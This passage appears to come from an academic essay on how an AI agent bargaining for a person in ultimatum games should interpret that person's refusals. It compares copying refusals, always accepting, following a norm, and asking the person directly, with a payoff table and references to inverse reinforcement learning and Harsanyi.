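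The loss from each treatment depends on why the person refused. In the table below, the first two rows show a reciprocal responder with a sensitivity Y of 0.10 in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, who believes the proposer expected acceptance. The last two rows show a person who wants only money and refuses low offers as a bargaining policy. This person plays ten games, and one refusal raises later offers to $5 if proposers can see it. All numbers are the value to the person in dollars.

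| Situation | Refuse every $2 offer | Accept | Follow the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, proposer could offer any amount | 2.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Reciprocity, proposer could offer only $2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy, proposers see refusals | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| Policy, refusals stay secret | 0 | 20 | 0 |

An agent that copies a person's refusals but ignores the reasons for them does badly. Acting for a reciprocal person, it gives up $2 even when the proposer had no choice, and acting for a person with a bargaining policy, it gives up $20 even when no one can learn from the refusals. Copying would work better if the agent had seen the person respond in all these situations, but few people will have left such a complete record.

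de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, traces this kind of error to inverse reinforcement learning itself. An observer who sees Miriam get a flu vaccine may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when what she values is not having the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that a system should represent why a person values something, by adding up its own value and the difference it makes to other things they value. Suppose that refusing $2 raises the chance of a $5 offer next time, rather than another $2, from 10 to 90 percent. The refusal is then worth 0.8 × 3, or $2.40, which is more than the $2 it costs. If no one will know about the refusal, it is worth nothing.

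An agent that missed this could do worse than lose $2. It might conclude that the person gets $2.80 worth of satisfaction from each refusal, since that explains their past choices as well as a dislike of accepting does. It would then have a reason to seek out stingy proposers and refuse their offers.

Accepting for the money avoids that danger and is best in the last row of the table. It costs the reciprocal person only 40 cents in the first row, but someone who resents unkindness more strongly would lose more. At a Y of 0.20, refusing would be worth $4.80. The bigger risk is that proposers learn what the agent does, since the same program may bargain for thousands of people. Someone who refused low offers to discourage them would lose that deterrent by using an agent that always accepts.

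The norm does well in the first three rows partly because its wording fits those cases. It would also refuse $2 from a proposer who believed the split was fair, whereas a reciprocal person might forgive that offer. Its fixed limit makes it a fragile bargaining policy, and Yudkowsky's formula for sometimes accepting lower offers would be safer. In the secret games, following the norm loses the whole $20, so the person would need to say whether it applies when no one is watching.

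If the person refused out of envy, the same figures don't settle what the agent should do. At an envy weight of 0.64, accepting $2 leaves the person worse off by the equivalent of $1.84, by their own measure, and both refusing and following the norm avoid that loss. Under Harsanyi's exclusion, this loss would not count, but he proposed the exclusion for judging the welfare of a whole society, where the proposer's $8 also counts. An agent that works for one person can honour a refusal without claiming it is good for everyone, much as a lawyer can decline a settlement that a client finds insulting.

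The agent could also ask the person what they want before any offers arrive. In his later paper, Harsanyi treats a person's own considered judgement as the best guide to their interests. For example, if a drug addict has thought carefully and seriously wants to quit, Harsanyi takes that as their real preference, even if they keep giving in to the urge. By the same reasoning, an agent should follow a responder's calm decision to take the money, despite a history of angry refusals. The agent would do better to ask about that decision directly than to infer it from practice offers, because people refuse more when they know an AI is learning from their replies.
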